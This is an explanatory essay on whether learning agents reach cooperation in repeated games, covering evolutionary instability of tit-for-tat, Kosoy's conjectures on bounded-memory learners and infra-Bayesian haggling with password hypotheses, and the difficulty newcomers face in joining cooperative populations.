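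*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) illustrates this with tit-for-tat. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators get 2 per round like everyone else, so their share can rise by chance. Defectors get 3 every round from unconditional cooperators, but only once from each tit-for-tat player. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.9, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 63% of the population.

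Populations can leave permanent defection in the same way. Suppose some players adopt the hidden offer from Matsui's leakage argument: they defect in the first round, but if their partner cooperated in that round, they then cooperate until the partner defects. Nobody in the population cooperates in the first round, so these players do as well as the other defectors. Now suppose a newcomer cooperates in the first two rounds and continues only while the partner has cooperated since the second round. At δ = 0.9, the newcomer averages 1.7 against players making the hidden offer and −0.19 against the rest, so it can invade once about 10% of the population makes the offer.

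Neither increasing nor limiting memory prevents cooperation from collapsing, since the strategies involved need only a few states. García and van Veelen (2018) describe early simulations by Robert Axelrod in which players could remember three rounds, which allows 2^70 strategies. Reciprocating strategies often dominated, but cooperation also collapsed into defection and then recovered. Later simulations by Lindgren, with a memory of up to five rounds and occasional mistakes, produced similar cycles. García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on which mutants tend to appear than on how sophisticated the players are.

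Their theorem is consistent with Fudenberg and Maskin's because it assumes that nobody makes mistakes. When players do make mistakes, an unconditional cooperator earns less than the natives. In a population that plays perfect tit-for-tat, for example, a native who defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator will go on defecting, and the cooperator will get −1 in every round until the next mistake. Mistakes therefore help keep unconditional cooperators from spreading, but Lindgren's cycles suggest that this protection may be weak when mutants keep arriving.

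Studies may find a cooperative strategy stable only because they considered few alternatives. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges this about its own winning strategy.

### Kosoy's conjecture

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, suggests that there are no good guarantees when learners have unlimited memory and see each other's entire history or source code, as the folk theorem illustrates. If they have finite memory or see only part of the history, Kosoy suggests, it may be possible to prove that they converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, or that they meet some other standard strong enough to count as "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's word for the reasoning that leads similar players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The folk theorem is proved, but the claim about limited memory and information is a conjecture.

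*Fixed points in mortal population games* defines a population game in which, each round, one randomly chosen agent from each population plays the stage game once. Each agent then dies with probability 1 − δ, and a newborn with no memories replaces it. The post proves that at least one distribution of the agents' histories is a fixed point, meaning that it stays the same from round to round. At a fixed point, an agent faces a steady stream of similar opponents. If agents learn to respond optimally to such a stream, then as δ approaches 1 the fixed points become Nash equilibria of the stage game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. The post leaves open whether populations converge to a fixed point.

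Agents in that game know nothing about the particular opponent they meet. Kosoy proposes to change this in one of several ways:

- Each agent sees a fixed, finite portion of the opponent's history.
- Each agent submits a finite automaton of limited size, which processes the opponent's history and reports the result. For programs, the automaton would process the opponent's source code instead.
- Each agent has full access to the history or the code but has finite memory, perhaps of order log(1/(1 − δ)) bits.

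The last formula is a guess at how much memory an agent needs to learn. An agent with a fixed amount of memory can't store probabilities to arbitrary precision, so it usually keeps making some avoidable errors however long it plays. But counting how often each kind of event has occurred may be enough. A game with discount factor δ lasts about 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and counting that high takes only about log₂(1/(1 − δ)) bits. At δ = 0.999, a counter needs about 10 bits, while a complete history of 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma takes 2,000 bits.

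Ten bits of memory is more than enough for a threat, since even the one-in-twenty schedule takes only five. In Heller and Mohlin's model, which is close to the first of Kosoy's settings, players see a small sample of a partner's past actions, and permanent defection is still an equilibrium. So the conjecture can't be true of all equilibria. It would have to be about where learning leads, and the proof would have to use some property of the learners as well as their limited memory.

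Kosoy (2015) had earlier tried to limit the threats themselves, in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*. The paper considers text-matching programs that cooperate only with some probability p, like the pair that held both players to 0.1. Kosoy describes them as making an infinite tower of threats, in which each program threatens to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability p, against anyone who doesn't make that threat, and so on. If the tower were finite, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat or, as a result, the one below it.

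The proposal therefore allows only a fixed number of levels. With one level, each program responds to the other's action and must have some action that it might take whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program could always cooperate if the other cooperates, but do so only very rarely if the other defects. If two such programs keep responding to each other, they eventually both cooperate and never stop. Kosoy also requires the equilibrium to survive small errors, with more harmful errors being rarer. Kosoy believes that mutual cooperation is the only outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma under these conditions, but gives no proof and leaves open whether the outcome is efficient in other games.

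### Agents that begin with high hopes

Kosoy's more recent idea of infra-Bayesian haggling describes learners who might reach efficient outcomes on their own. It responds to a problem with ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict its partner only if its initial beliefs give some probability to what the partner actually does. Two agents of equal complexity generally can't both meet this condition, because neither can represent everything the other might do.

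An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of a partner's behaviour and leave the rest open. The agent then plans for the worst that the open part allows. In haggling, each agent has a finite list of such hypotheses and follows these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that experience has contradicted.
2. Of those that remain, find the ones that promise the highest payoff.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its initial probability.
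4. Play the best strategy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then return to step 1.

An agent's list of hypotheses about its partner always includes one that nothing can contradict, which is that the partner might do anything. Each hypothesis is a machine with finitely many states, and the agent must always be able to return it to its starting state. This rules out the hypothesis that the partner plays Grim, since an agent who tested it by defecting could never recover. Aumann and Sorin's limit on recall has the same purpose. Neither approach limits what the agents themselves can see.

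The proposal includes a proof about a single agent. If the partner's behaviour fits some hypothesis on the agent's list, then as δ approaches 1 the agent gets at least the payoff predicted under that hypothesis. The agent may spend a long time on false hypotheses, but it tries those with higher predicted payoffs first. As long as nothing contradicts a hypothesis, each complete cycle through its states yields about the predicted payoff. Losses can build up only in rounds outside these cycles. If there are 100 hypotheses with at most 20 states each, there are at most 2,100 such rounds, however long the game lasts.

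However, the theorem guarantees little when two of these agents play each other. A partner who keeps changing hypotheses may not fit any hypothesis on the list except "the partner might do anything". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that hypothesis guarantees a payoff of only 0, which a player can already get by always defecting.

The argument for cooperation between agents relies on password hypotheses. In the coordination game, one such hypothesis is "after I play B, B, A, my partner will play A for as long as I do". There is one for every sequence of moves, and if any of them were true, the agent could earn a long-run average payoff of 2. The agent therefore tries them all before it settles for a hypothesis under which it would earn only 1, such as "my partner always plays B". To test a password, it plays that sequence and then plays A, moving on to another hypothesis if its partner plays B.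 If both agents happen to finish their passwords in the same round, they both keep playing A, because neither sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis.

The two agents should eventually finish a password at the same time if they have enough passwords to try. Suppose hypotheses have at most 20 states, and each new choice has at least a 10% chance of being a password hypothesis. Each agent then finishes a new password about every 200 rounds, so their timing can line up in about 200 × 200 = 40,000 ways. There are just over a million passwords of up to 19 moves, so a match is likely before the agents run out of passwords. The conjecture is that in any game with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, agents reach it with a probability that approaches 1 as their hypotheses grow more complex, provided that password hypotheses keep enough weight and vary enough in length. The argument treats the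 timing as random, but nobody has proved that it is.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents begin with the hope of getting 3 in every round from a partner who always cooperates. Both defect, and both see that they were wrong. They then try hypotheses that promise slightly less, such as a partner who tolerates defection in most rounds. Their demands keep falling until the two are compatible, and where they end up depends on how quickly each agent gives in:

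- If the agents are similar, their demands meet close to 2 each, and they may settle on mutual cooperation.
- If Player 1 has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, Player 1 runs out of them sooner and accepts an arrangement in which Player 2 sometimes defects alone.
- If Player 1 has far fewer, Player 1's demand may fall to 0 while Player 2 is still asking for a lot. Player 1 could then accept an arrangement that gives Player 2 up to 8/3. But it is more likely that Player 1 falls back on "the partner might do anything" and defects forever, which leaves both with 0.

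A second conjecture therefore allows for failure. Under it, two haggling agents end up either close to a Pareto-efficient outcome or with one agent playing the strategy that is safest against any opponent and the other playing a best reply to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second outcome is permanent mutual defection. In the battle of the sexes it is less harmful, because if one player insists on their favourite action, the other chooses it too.

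The conjecture covers only two players whose hypotheses involve no probabilities. With more players, a group can settle too early. Suppose three players can get 3, 3 and 1 by asking for those amounts, but if the first two both ask for 2, they get 2 each and the third gets 0. If everyone starts by asking for 3 and lowers their demands at a similar rate, the first two settle for 2 each, and all three get less than they would have with 3, 3 and 1.

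Haggling also doesn't settle Kosoy's conjecture about population games. Two agents who keep meeting can stay with an arrangement once they find it, but in a population game agents face a new opponent every round, though they may be able to see each other's histories. According to the proposal, reaching efficiency there would take a new idea, perhaps hypotheses about what share of the population is cooperative.

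### Joining a population that already cooperates

If a population has already learned to cooperate, a newcomer might expect to fit in easily. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, show that this can fail even when everyone in the population is a good learner. They make two assumptions:

- Each member is consistent, which means that, whatever its partner does, it almost always does nearly as well as the best single action would have done against the partner's actual moves.
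- Members are compatible, which means that when any two of them meet, they almost always do about as well as in some Pareto-efficient equilibrium of the stage game.

Compatibility requires little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the only stage-game equilibrium is mutual defection. In the coordination game, it requires the members to do about as well as if both chose A.

A stranger may do badly if the members rely on a convention it doesn't know. Each player in this model has private preferences, and the members could use their first k moves as a code to tell each other what they want. They then play an efficient equilibrium and treat anyone who gets the code wrong as an impostor. Robson's mutants used such a handshake to find each other, but here it also excludes well-meaning strangers. With two actions and a five-move code, a stranger who has never seen the population play gets the code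 wrong about 97% of the time. The partner then falls back on a safe learning rule, which may never reveal the partner's preferences. In the worst case, the stranger can't tell which outcome would be good for the partner, and the partner loses everything it could have gained.

Loftin and colleagues therefore let the newcomer watch members play each other first. Their assumptions that members are consistent and compatible both matter. Members who are consistent but not compatible may settle on inefficient outcomes, and in some such populations the newcomer can't learn to do better however long it watches. If members are compatible but not consistent, one mistake can lead to permanent punishment, so the newcomer has to copy the code perfectly.

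If both assumptions hold, the newcomer needs to imitate a member only until the two players reach a good pattern of play. It then commits to a strategy whose best reply gives the partner about as much as that pattern did. A consistent partner will learn to respond well. The number of games the newcomer has to watch grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but not with the length of the whole game. With two actions, the main factor in the bound on this number is about 4,000 for a five-round imitation phase, compared with 4^101 for imitating a member throughout a 100-round game.
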